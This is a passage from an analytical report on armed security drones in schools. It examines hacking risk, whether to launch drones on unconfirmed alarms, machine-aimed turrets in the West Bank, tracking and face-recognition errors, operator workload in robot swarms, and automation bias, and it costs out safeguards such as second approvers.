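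Verkada disputes how many cameras the hacker viewed. It said it had no evidence of access to more than some of the cameras of 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. Both figures may be right, since the hacker could have opened only some of the 150,000 cameras within reach. But the government also alleged that Verkada had no central system for logging activity and raising alerts, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024). If so, the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. The government's complaint also alleged that Verkada learned of the breach only when the hacker told the media, California Insider reported. Verkada settled in 2024 but rejected the allegations.

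The known access was to pictures and information, not to weapons. In a school with armed drones, the pictures alone could show someone planning an attack where the drone boxes hang and, during the attack, where pupils were hiding. If a hacker could also change the pictures or raise an alarm, the crew might launch drones for no reason or search the wrong end of the building. The pilots could still check what was happening through the drones' own cameras, unless the hacker could interfere with those too.

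Control over the drones themselves would be far worse. Campus Guardian Angel's main safeguard is that a person decides whether to spray or ram, and an intruder who could send the pilot's commands would bypass that person. The Verkada case shows that a single breach can reach many places when one company connects them all, and Campus Guardian Angel plans to serve many schools from one city. The case is not evidence that anyone could take control of the company's drones.

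A switch at the school would limit this risk by keeping the gel physically disabled until the school's own alarm system, on a separate network, went into lockdown. Someone who hacked the Austin control system could then fly a drone but not spray anyone. The switch would not delay a real response, because staff raise the alarm anyway. The drone could still ram people, so the switch would also need to limit its speed.

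### Launching first, deciding on force later

Instant alarms can save lives. At Apalachee High School in Georgia, where a gunman killed two pupils and two teachers in September 2024, a teacher saw a lockdown warning on his classroom screen before he heard any shots. He told Bailey, Mascarenhas and colleagues (*Panic buttons and phone alerts*, 2026) that the warning gave him critical time to get his pupils into a corner and turn off the lights. When someone began shooting outside an elementary school in Valdosta, Georgia, an administrator started a lockdown within 37 seconds and nobody was hurt, according to Centegix's *New 2026 K-12 School Safety Trends Report* (2026). Centegix sells the system, so it has an interest in choosing good examples, but the benefit is plausible.

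However, these cases support locking doors quickly, not using a weapon quickly. Federal guidance from September 2026 recommends making pupils safe before working out whether a report is a hoax, according to Education Week's *'Swatting' Disrupts Schools. New Federal Guidance Shows How to Respond* (2026). That order makes sense for a lockdown because the school can reverse it when it learns the truth, but a ramming is irreversible.

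Waiting to confirm an alarm before launching makes the drones considerably less effective. In the earlier example of a two-minute attack, the drones prevented about 40 per cent of the shots. If the crew had first spent 15 seconds confirming the alarm, the drones would have prevented about 29 per cent.

Fifteen seconds would also be too short to rule out a gunman in most of the hoaxes. The University of Kentucky came closest in August 2025, when a caller reported gunfire near its library. Police responded within two minutes and quickly established from campus cameras that there was no threat, so the university never sent an alert, according to WTOP's *College campuses nationwide rocked by dangerous 'swatting' incidents* (2025). The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism found that some Michigan police departments also recognised a Purgatory member's calls as false. These checks are worth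 making, but although a crew can see a gunman in a second, it can take over an hour to prove that there isn't one in a large building.

It is sensible to launch the drones on an unconfirmed alarm but to allow force only if the crew sees a person attacking or about to attack and a second person agrees. If the crew saw nobody like that, it would keep looking and the gel would stay locked. The crew could check the alarm while the drones were flying, so this rule would delay the response much less than waiting to launch.

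This separation would remove most of the danger from a simple false alarm. At Gardner Edgerton, the drones would have found a sick child and no weapon. But it depends on the crew making the right judgement every time, and they would have to make it very often. Centegix counted more than 346,000 alerts across the country in 2025–26, and about 1 per cent, or 3,460, concerned threats serious enough to lock down a whole school. If American schools have 50 shootings a year of the kind Education Week counts, the roughly 18,000 locations Centegix serves would have about nine of them, or one for every 380 or so lockdown alerts.

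Many of the other alerts were no doubt real threats, and some involved gunmen who hit nobody, as at Valdosta. But if crews launched drones in response to every alert and wrongly used force in 1 per cent of the cases without a shooting, they would wrongly use force nearly four times for each shooting they faced. Parents might accept that if the drones reliably saved lives and a mistake meant a few painful hours from pepper gel, but ramming a child at 60 miles per hour would be much harder to accept.

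The crew's expectations could raise or lower that error rate. People who have just heard that four students are dead may mistake an umbrella for a rifle. After a hundred false alarms, they may hesitate over a real gunman. Mya Norman, a chemistry instructor who hid under her desk at Arkansas, told the Associated Press in a report that WHYY republished that she feared people would start to treat alerts like tornado warnings, which locals respond to by going outside to watch.

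Launching the drones also carries some risk. A two-pound drone flying at 30 miles per hour or more could injure someone who steps out of a classroom, and its siren could start a rush for the exits like the one that hurt two students in South Carolina. Because the drones' batteries last 15 minutes, a search as long as Chattanooga's would need at least six waves of them. A crew that has not seen a gunman could reduce these risks by flying more slowly and keeping the sirens off, but it would take longer to reach a gunman if there were one.

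The equipment also has to separate the decision to look from the decision to spray, because the same crew may make both within a minute. Without a firing lock-out, a pilot who already believes the alarm can start spraying with one press of a button.

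## Machine-aimed tear gas and sponge rounds in the West Bank

Pilots aim the drones in American schools. In 2022 the Israeli army began testing turrets in the occupied West Bank that use software for part of the aiming. A soldier selects a person on a screen, and a computer tracks that person and times the shot. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped rounds into streets full of civilians, including children, so they are the closest documented case to a machine-aimed weapon in a school. Neither the army nor the manufacturer appears to have published how often the turrets hit the wrong person.

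### Who chooses the target and who fires

The Israeli newspaper Haaretz revealed the first turret in September 2022, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). It stood over a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where soldiers and protesters had often clashed. The army said the turret would fire only sponge-tipped rounds during the pilot, according to AURDIP's reprint of the Haaretz article, *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*.

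By 6 October two more turrets stood on a guard tower above al-Aroub, a crowded refugee camp. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly filled the camp with tear gas, according to *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The army's promise either applied only to Hebron or did not last long. Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies involved in the occupation, lists a third site at Aida refugee camp in Bethlehem, but no other source appears to confirm it.

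Soldiers inside the tower fire the turrets by pressing a button. Michal Mor, chief executive of Smart Shooter, the Israeli company that makes the turrets, told the Associated Press that a person always selects the target and the ammunition. The turrets therefore have a human in the loop, but there is a delay between the person's approval and the shot.

The software in Smart Shooter's rifle sight draws a box around a target, the shooter locks on with a switch, and the rifle then fires only when its aim is right (Wasserbly, 2023). The company advertises the sight for shooting at someone who is hiding behind a hostage. Once the shooter has pulled the trigger, the computer "makes the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". The turrets also hold each shot until algorithms have assessed distance, wind and speed.

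*Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets* (Min, 2022) quotes Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old who lives in al-Aroub, as saying that a soldier "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". His account sounds contradictory but fits this design.

The wait between approval and firing is probably too short to matter when the target is in the open. But if people keep crossing in front of him, it could last long enough for him to drop what he is holding or raise his hands. A school weapon that worked this way would need approvals that expired within a fraction of a second. Otherwise, a pilot could authorise a shot at an armed boy and the computer could fire after the boy had surrendered.

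A soldier can also switch off the rifle sight's fire-holding feature and shoot at will, according to SlashGear's *These High-Tech 'Smart Scopes' Could Be America's Best Answer To Enemy Drones*. Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026), the brochure for the company's current remote weapon station, lists automatic scanning and detection, and both "Automatic & Manual" engagement. It does not specify whether a person still has to press a trigger in automatic mode.

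### What the army and residents say

The army told the Associated Press that the turrets keep soldiers out of danger, improve supervision of what they do, and let them aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body. Mor said soldiers could lock on to one person in a crowd, and even to one part of that person's body. Such precision would be an advantage, because a sponge round does far less harm to a thigh than to an eye.

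Mor went further with Min, saying that after the soldier locks on, "none of the bystanders can be hit". No aiming software can guarantee that. A sponge round travelling at 80 metres a second takes about 0.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a running child covers three metres in that time. The computer can allow for the target's movement, but it cannot change the round's course after firing if somebody else steps into its path.

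Abu Hishesh described almost nightly clashes and said that the turrets fired without warning and faster than soldiers could. He also said that soldiers used them when they saw "a little boy". This is one resident's account, and it does not establish that a turret has hit a child. Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, objected that hundreds of people pass the Shuhada Street turret, so any failure could affect many of them. He also feared that someone might hack it.

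Better aim does little to protect bystanders from tear gas. A canister that lands where the soldier intended still releases a cloud, and a shopkeeper in al-Aroub said people there had learned to keep their doors and windows shut. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *Residents of refugee camps outside Bethlehem suffer repeated high levels of exposure* describes the same problem in two other camps, without mentioning the turrets. Accurate aim would matter more in a school that used pepper gel, which spreads much less than gas.

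Little more has been reported about the turrets since. TRT World's *Occupied West Bank Palestinians 'exhausted' by intense Israeli surveillance*, written during the Gaza war, reported only that the army had confirmed a test in late 2022. The army does not appear to have announced the results or whether the test ended.

In 2022 the Israeli army said that its plans for crowd control did not include remote-controlled live fire. In December 2024 Israeli Army Radio reported that the army was acquiring dozens of systems for the West Bank, including towers that fire live ammunition by remote control, according to The New Arab's *Israel expands use of dystopian technology in the West Bank* (2024) and Middle East Eye. These towers come from another company, Rafael, and had been used in Gaza since 2008, so they were not developed from the sponge-round turrets.

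Smart Shooter's stations can also carry lethal weapons. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Israel's Defence Ministry had ordered SMASH Hopper stations for 6.7 million shekels to shoot down drones near the northern border. The 2026 brochure lists only rifles as compatible weapons. The same kind of aiming system can therefore direct a sponge round or a bullet, so a school that bought one would rely on the ammunition to keep it less-lethal.

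### How software aims at a moving person

The software has to find everyone in the picture before it can aim. A detector draws a box around each body many times a second. In al-Aroub, a soldier then chooses which box to target. A fully automatic weapon would follow a rule instead, such as choosing the body closest to a detected gun.

Following the chosen person is harder, because the detector processes each frame separately and does not link a boy in one frame to the same boy in the next. A second program, called a tracker, gives each person a number and predicts where they will be next, usually by assuming a steady speed. For example, a boy three metres along a corridor and moving at two metres a second should be at 3.2 metres a tenth of a second later. The tracker then matches the detector's new boxes to its predictions by how much they overlap, and often by clothing and colour as well.

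When one person passes behind another, the hidden person has no box. The tracker keeps moving that person's predicted position forward at the old speed and waits for a box to appear nearby.

Once the tracker has a position and speed, the computer works out how long the round will take to arrive and aims at where the target should be by then. The turret also has to turn fast enough to follow the target. Smart Shooter's current station turns at up to 20 degrees a second, or 40 as an option. A child running at five metres a second past a turret ten metres away crosses its view at nearly 29 degrees a second, so the standard version would fall behind. The company built it to lock on to people up to 800 metres away, and distant people cross the view much more slowly. A school could buy a faster mount, but a record of accurate fire at long range would be weak evidence of accuracy in a cafeteria.

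### One armed pupil and twenty fleeing ones

Suppose an overhead camera is filming a school corridor with 21 pupils in it. The tracker has numbered one of them 7. That pupil is carrying a pistol and walking at 1.5 metres a second, while the other 20 are running away. An operator selects number 7, and the weapon locks on.

A pupil in a similar dark hoodie, number 12, then stumbles past and hides the gunman, number 7, from the camera for one second. The tracker predicts that the gunman will reappear 1.5 metres further on, but he has stopped to shoot. The fleeing pupil is now one metre past him, only half a metre from the predicted position. A tracker that relies on position therefore gives number 7 to the fleeing pupil.

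The weapon is now aiming at the wrong child, but the operator's screen may look the same, with the box still labelled 7 and the target still locked. If the operator has already approved the shot, the computer may fire as soon as the fleeing pupil is clear of the crowd.

Comparing clothes would often prevent this mistake, though less reliably among pupils in uniform or on blurred video. The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of crossings. If each of the 20 pupils crosses in front of the gunman once, a tracker that handles 99 per cent of crossings correctly has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. If it handles 95 per cent correctly, the chance is 64 per cent.

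A designer could make the weapon drop its lock whenever two boxes overlap, and require a person to select the target again. The designer could also prevent it from firing unless the latest frame showed the gun in the target's hand. That check would stop most shots at fleeing pupils, except when the software mistook a phone or crisp bag for a gun, as at Kenwood. Both rules would slow the weapon in a crowd, when an attacker is most dangerous, and the second would block it whenever the attacker's body hid the gun.

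### How often trackers lose people

Researchers measure such mistakes on film of crowds in which people have marked every person by hand. MOT20, a benchmark published in 2020, uses film of dense crowds shot from a raised camera. *ByteTrack* (Zhang et al., 2022) reported 1,223 identity switches on its test clips. The clips last about three minutes in total and contain 1,242 people, so the tracker made roughly one switch for every 17 seconds that a person was in view.

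This rate does not apply directly to a weapon, though it would be alarming in one. The clips show more than 100 people at a time on average, far more than the corridor in the example. Many switches also happen because the tracker loses someone and later gives that person a new number. A weapon that made this error would lose its target, which is much safer than moving its lock to a bystander. The benchmark's total does not separate the two errors.

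DanceTrack may be closer to a school in one respect, because its videos show dancers who often dress alike and keep changing places. Sun and colleagues (2022), who created it, tested ByteTrack on it using IDF1, a score that reaches 100 if the tracker finds everyone and never confuses them. ByteTrack detected the dancers very well but scored 53.9, compared with 75.2 on MOT20. Similar clothes and sudden turns caused more trouble than the size of the crowd.

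Trackers have improved since then. MOTRv2, published by Zhang, Wang and Zhang in 2023, scored 71.7 on the same videos of dancers, and newer programs may well do better. A school still could not work out from a higher average score how often a weapon would lock on to the wrong child. The videos show dancers rather than people fleeing gunfire, and the cameras do not shake as they would on a drone flying at 30 miles per hour. A benchmark made for weapons would measure how often the tracker gives a chosen person's number to somebody else, and how long the error lasts.

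### Recognising children's faces

A weapon can follow a person without identifying him. A designer might still add face recognition to find an attacker again after losing him, or to stop the weapon from firing at staff. Face recognition tends to work less well on children. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that they wrongly matched two different people more often when those people were children or elderly than when they were middle-aged.

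More recent results on children are better than that finding might suggest. In *Face Recognition in Children*, Bahmani and Schuckers (2022) tested several programs on Young Face Aging, a collection of children's photographs. When set to wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different children, the best program recognised the same child 98.3 per cent of the time after six months and 94.9 per cent after three years.

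These are good results for checking one child against one photograph, but comparing one face with the photographs of all 1,800 pupils at Deltona at that threshold would produce about two false matches on average. The system would also fail to recognise about 31 pupils from photographs six months old, and about 92 from photographs three years old. A drone would probably make more errors, because its camera captures blurred faces and the backs of heads. However, a weapon that only had to find someone it had lost a minute earlier could compare two recent images, so a child's growth would not matter.

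### PaintCam Eve

PaintCam Eve, a home security camera announced in April 2024, would have used face recognition to help decide whom to shoot. OZ-IT, a Slovenian company, advertised that the camera could fire paintballs or tear-gas pellets at intruders. It would recognise familiar faces, warn a stranger to leave and shoot if the stranger stayed.

The owner would set the rule beforehand, and the machine could apply it to anyone who came up the path, which is close to the standing instruction that Axon's ethics board wanted to forbid. A neighbour's child looking for a lost ball is also a stranger, and may not understand the warning. In a school, the rule would endanger pupils the camera failed to recognise and would not target a gunman who was enrolled there.

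OZ-IT promoted the camera on Kickstarter, a website where people fund products before they are finished. It is unclear whether any customer received one, and no independent test appears to be public. PaintCam Eve is evidence that a company was willing to advertise automatic firing to households, but not that the technology worked.

### Whether machine aiming could reduce stray hits

Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies autonomous weapons, told the Associated Press that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotion. He also worried about the lack of international rules for them. His argument about aim is plausible. Fear worsens a person's aim, while an automated system can stay steady and wait for a gap between two bystanders that a person would miss. A remote pilot relying on video can also confuse two pupils in dark hoodies, so automated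 systems should be compared with fallible people.

But better aim reduces only the bystander hits caused by missed shots. Suppose people fire 100 rounds by hand and hit eight bystanders, six because they miss and two because they choose the wrong person. If software cuts the hits from misses to one but targets the wrong person six times, it still hits seven bystanders, only one fewer despite its better aim.

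Researchers could find out which effect is larger by running a trial like the one Campus Guardian Angel's crew needs, in a school full of adult volunteers, but with padding, harmless marking rounds and child-sized moving dummies added. They would randomly assign the operator to aim by hand or with the software, and people who did not know which method was used would count the marks. The attacker would sometimes drop the gun or change direction behind someone. The independent audit that Axon's board wanted for aiming software could include such a trial, with results broken down by the volunteers' skin colour and clothing and by the dummies' size.

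The researchers should count bystanders hit per incident as well as per round, because operators who trust the software may fire more often. If hand-aiming hit a bystander in 10 per cent of incidents and the software halved that, a test would need about 435 runs with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those runs would be laborious but feasible with marking rounds, and a manufacturer that claims its weapon cannot hit bystanders should be able to pay for them.

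## Experiments with one operator and many robots

Campus Guardian Angel needs a crew of 11 to fly a wave of three drones. To cover more schools with the same staff, the company would have to give each person several drones, which would work only if the drones were more autonomous. In a field test for the US military, one person supervised about 100 robots in a mock town and seemed overloaded only about 3 per cent of the time. But nobody in that test had to decide whether to hurt a stranger they saw on a screen. That decision takes a person's full attention, so an operator may be able to supervise only one robot that is about to use force.

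### The OFFSET field exercises

The test was part of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid teams to develop robot swarms for fighting in cities. The programme included six exercises at army training towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the last one, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their team used small drones and wheeled robots.

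Two people took turns as swarm commander. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with a symbol for each robot, and chose tasks, such as searching the outside of a building, from a menu. Software chose nearby robots with the right cameras. Each robot then planned its own route, and drones flew back by themselves when their batteries ran low. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander was like a quarterback, who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it. A single order could involve nearly 60 robots.

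The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On 16 November, one commander sent out 103 different robots, but only 91 real ones were available, so at least 12 were simulated. Simulated robots are easier to supervise because they never block each other's way, whereas the real ones often did. Two days later, the team set out 140 real robots, but its two commanders shared the work.

The commanders had help from other people, who changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed on the orders. A colleague often told the commander which task to start next. A second OFFSET team, which describes its work in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. Its commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. "One operator" therefore means one person giving orders to the robots with a team's support.

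### How hard the commanders worked

The researchers estimated workload mainly from physical signs. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these measurements into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1 per cent) reached 60, which amounts to about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours.

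The overload came in bursts, when many robots launched together or equipment failed. The 3 per cent figure, which IEEE Spectrum reported as a sign that people can manage such swarms, is therefore a fair guide to a long mission but a poor one to an emergency that lasts a minute or two. In the first 35 minutes of 16 November, while visitors watched and the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, 16 per cent of the scores reached 60. The longest unbroken overload, on a day when the communications network kept failing, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, which is longer than most school shootings would last by Marston's estimate.

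The scores are rough. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers took the visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the speech recording failed during several. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which probably led the software to overstate their physical effort. The true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3.1 per cent.

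The commanders' impressions were not a reliable check either. One of them accounted for 263 of the 377 overload scores but said afterwards that overload had never affected performance. That may be true, since Adams and colleagues measured effort, not mistakes. But a school could not safely count on its operators to report when they had too much to do.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on it for four years, so a school could not expect a newly hired operator to do as well.

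### What the commanders did not have to judge

Printed tags, similar to large barcodes, represented people, bombs and clues in the mock town. When a robot read a tag, it looked up whether the tag meant a civilian or an enemy, and a suitably equipped robot could then "secure" the enemy by radio signal. A correctly read tag left no doubt about who was dangerous. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less certain recognition might add to the commander's workload. Without tags, a school crew would have to tell a gunman from a resource deputy, or a rifle from a clarinet.

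The team had found live video of little use in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and the robots lost contact inside buildings. School crews work indoors and depend on live video for almost everything.

The commanders found it hardest to deal with individual robots. One recalled having to pick out only the simulated drones for launch, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. The same commander said position reports sometimes arrived at least 30 seconds late, and that "we were flying blind". A school operator choosing one drone and one person to spray would be doing this slow, error-prone work, and a 30-second delay would use up half of Campus Guardian Angel's 60-second target.

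### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person then needs to restore its performance.

Suppose a robot can work alone for 10 seconds and then needs five seconds of attention. During those 10 seconds, the operator can help two other robots for five seconds each and return to the first just in time. The operator can therefore handle three robots:

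fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 10/5 + 1 = 3

This assumes that the operator always arrives on time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT), when a robot needs help but isn't getting it. The operator may be busy with another robot or may not have noticed the problem. In either case, the robot is out of proper action for longer, as if the interaction had taken more time. If each robot waits five seconds, the operator can handle only two:

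fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 10/(5 + 5) + 1 = 2

A pilot who flies a drone by hand can't leave it alone for even a second or two in a corridor. The neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is 1 however skilled the pilot is. A company can use fewer pilots per drone only if its drones become more autonomous.

The formula also helps explain how one person could supervise 100 robots. If each robot needed five seconds of separate attention, it would have to work alone for 495 seconds, or more than eight minutes, between interactions. The OFFSET commanders usually avoided this by giving one order to a whole group of robots. That works for searching the outsides of buildings, but a crew could not sensibly give one order to spray a whole group of people.

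No single fan-out applies to every system. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a new display for supervising drones, still treats fan-out as the usual measure but calculates it from activity time and interaction time. Fan-out varies so much with the task and the controls that a universal limit would be impractical, according to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026).

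Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences and had one of four levels of computer help, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Including waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of help.

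Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed help caused 63 per cent of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Even with automatic firing, waiting reduced the fan-out by 36 per cent. The people who received the computer's advice on rearranging their schedules did especially badly in the hard sessions, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. With only three people at each level, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the result suggests that more computer help does not always leave an operator with more attention to spare.

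### One emergency, then two

Nobody appears to have published neglect or interaction times for armed school drones, so this example uses assumed numbers. Suppose the drones launch and search a school by themselves. Each can search safely for 10 seconds before the operator has to look at its picture, and each look takes five seconds. One operator could then supervise three drones, the number in each box at Deltona.

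If a second school raises an alarm and three more drones launch there, the operator needs 30 seconds to look at all six. In that time, each drone searches for 10 seconds, waits for 15 and gets five seconds of attention, so the operator sees each one only twice a minute. Because the drones spend half their time waiting, six do no more supervised work than three would, and any help for the second school reduces the help for the first.

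The operator would also need a moment to remember which building was on the screen. If this added three seconds to each look, the fan-out would fall from 3 to 2.25, so in practice one operator could handle two drones. Two alarms at once are realistic enough to plan for, since hoax callers sometimes target several places on the same day.

When a drone finds someone who may be the gunman, its neglect time drops to zero and the fan-out to 1. He could drop the gun at any moment, or a child could run in front of him, so nobody should leave the drone alone with him for even 10 seconds. If the operator spends 20 seconds on that encounter, a drone that finds an armed person at the second school may have to wait that long. Better flying software would not shorten the wait. The company would need a second person, or a machine that decided by itself whether to use force.

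A sudden increase in the number of drones may also make them harder to follow. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of simulated swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and they had to report its colour. They were less accurate after the swarm had suddenly grown by eight drones or more, and some described feeling panicked. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, so the study gives little reason to worry about one extra wave of three drones. It matters more for a large school that launches many boxes together. The task was also much simpler than judging whether someone is holding a gun.

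### Police pilots with several drones

American police have started to fly several unarmed drones per pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally allows a person to fly only one small drone at a time but can waive that rule. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone maker, states that Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four of its drones. The FAA later created a faster process for public-safety agencies and approved 12 more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police.

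These agencies are a small part of the more than 1,000 public-safety agencies that had FAA waivers to send drones to emergencies by February 2026. That count comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and appears in TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026).

Skydio's examples fit the fan-out formula well. A pilot sends a fresh drone to replace one with a low battery, or sends another to a new call while the first flies home by itself. The drones with long neglect times are travelling through open air, and the pilot concentrates on the one at the scene. The article is advertising and gives no accident or error rates. Even a perfect safety record would show only that one person can oversee four flying cameras, which is weak evidence that one person could safely oversee four armed drones among children.

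The FAA's rules cover outdoor flight, so a company that flew drones only inside schools would probably not need a waiver. The company, the school district or the state would then decide how many drones each pilot could fly.

### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

Supervision protects pupils only if the supervisor notices when the machine is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that usually warned them of problems. When it failed to do so, they noticed 59 per cent of the problems, while students without the computer noticed 97 per cent. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, students took it about 65 per cent of the time.

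Trained people may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries who did the same task. The cadets also train to work with AI, which may explain the difference. However, fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part, and nobody was in danger. The survey is modest evidence that training helps, but it does not show how an operator would perform while watching a gunman on a screen.

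Other studies also suggest that experience matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real jobs. This counts in favour of Campus Guardian Angel's hostage-rescue veterans but is less reassuring about its young drone racers.

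The design of the controls matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A pilot would probably approve too many targets if approving one took a single press but rejecting one required opening a menu.

Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. They presumably checked less because they so rarely found a mistake. Total errors could still fall if the software improved enough, but the supervisor would be more likely to miss each one that remained.

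Rare threats are also easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. By the earlier estimate, a school crew might see about 380 lockdown alerts for every shooting, so real gunmen would be even rarer than the tools in the 1-in-100 test. A company could mix realistic practice alarms into the crew's work, much as airports show baggage screeners false images of weapons. This would do no harm during a real attack, provided the weapons stayed locked during practice.

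Long periods of watching also reduce accuracy. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent within about half an hour. This is a bigger problem for a guard who watches an automatic weapon all day for mistakes than for a crew that starts watching its screens when an alarm sounds.

This kind of supervision failed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet it had mistaken for a missile, killing both crew members. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. British investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado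 had not trained enough to recognise false alarms.

Patriot batteries used automation to deal with fast missiles, but they also monitored airspace where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board noted that with so many flights, even a very rare error could kill someone on the same side. Schools have the same imbalance, with hundreds of innocent people around one attacker.

Distrust of the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An operator who simply learns to distrust the machine may therefore hurt people it would not have harmed.

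### What the safeguards would cost in seconds

The simplest safeguard is to assign one pilot to each armed drone. This adds no delay while there are enough pilots, but a Campus Guardian Angel crew has too few pilots for two schools at once, so another crew would have to cover the second school.

Bill King planned for four crews to cover all the schools in Texas. Suppose the state has 9,000 public schools, each raises lockdown alerts as often as the locations in Centegix's national count, and each alert occupies a crew for 30 minutes. If the alerts arrived independently during school hours, about eight of roughly 1,700 a year would come when all four crews were busy. If each alert occupied a crew for 82 minutes, as long as the hoax search at Chattanooga, the number would rise to about 140. A wave of hoaxes would make the shortage of crews worse, because those alerts would arrive together.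 A school that called when every crew was busy could wait many minutes, and its drones would be useless in the meantime unless they acted without an operator.

A second approver could stop some mistakes but would delay the weapon's use. No measured times appear to be public. A person already watching the same drone might need about three seconds to approve, while one who had to leave another task might need 10. In the earlier example of a gunman who fires steadily for two minutes, each second of delay gives him time to fire a little under 1 per cent of his shots.

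The benefit of a second approver depends on how independently the two people judge. Suppose each would wrongly approve force against 5 per cent of the unarmed people whom the system flagged. If they judged independently, both would be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the second person simply followed the first in half the cases, that would rise to about 2.6 per cent. The second approver should therefore decide without knowing the pilot's answer and, where possible, see a different camera view. Requiring both to agree also makes it more likely that force is wrongly withheld against a real gunman. If each person would wrongly hold back in 5 per cent of real attacks, and they judged independently, that error would rise to nearly 10 per cent.

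The third safeguard is to let a drone spray or ram only while a pilot is attending to it. The pilot would need to have the drone's picture open, with the picture less than, say, half a second old, and be holding down a button. This adds almost no delay when each drone has its own pilot. With one operator for six drones, it could take 15 seconds for the operator to attend to a drone, or longer if the operator was dealing with someone else.

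| Safeguard | Assumed delay | Extra shots in a steady two-minute attack |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone, with enough pilots | 0 seconds | None |
| Second approver already watching | 3 seconds | 2.5% |
| Second approver called from another task | 10 seconds | 8% |
| No firing while unattended, one pilot per drone | 0 seconds | None |
| No firing while unattended, one operator for six drones | Up to 15 seconds in the example | Up to 12.5% |

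Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto system, in which the weapon fired if the operator did nothing. Their 30-second veto period would use half of the company's 60 seconds, so a school system would need a much shorter one. With a five-second veto period and six drones, an operator who checked the drones in a fixed order would see the right one during that period only about one time in three. A warning sound would help, unless two drones gave warnings at once. A distracted operator is likely to do nothing, so the weapon should instead stay locked unless the operator approves the shot.

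Holding down a button doesn't prove that the pilot is looking carefully, because people can do it out of habit. Even if such lapses are rare, they endanger any pupil who is on the screen at the time. An eye tracker in the pilot's goggles could check where the pilot was looking, but a pilot can look straight at a phone and mistake it for a gun.

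## Injuries to children from pepper spray, Tasers and impacts

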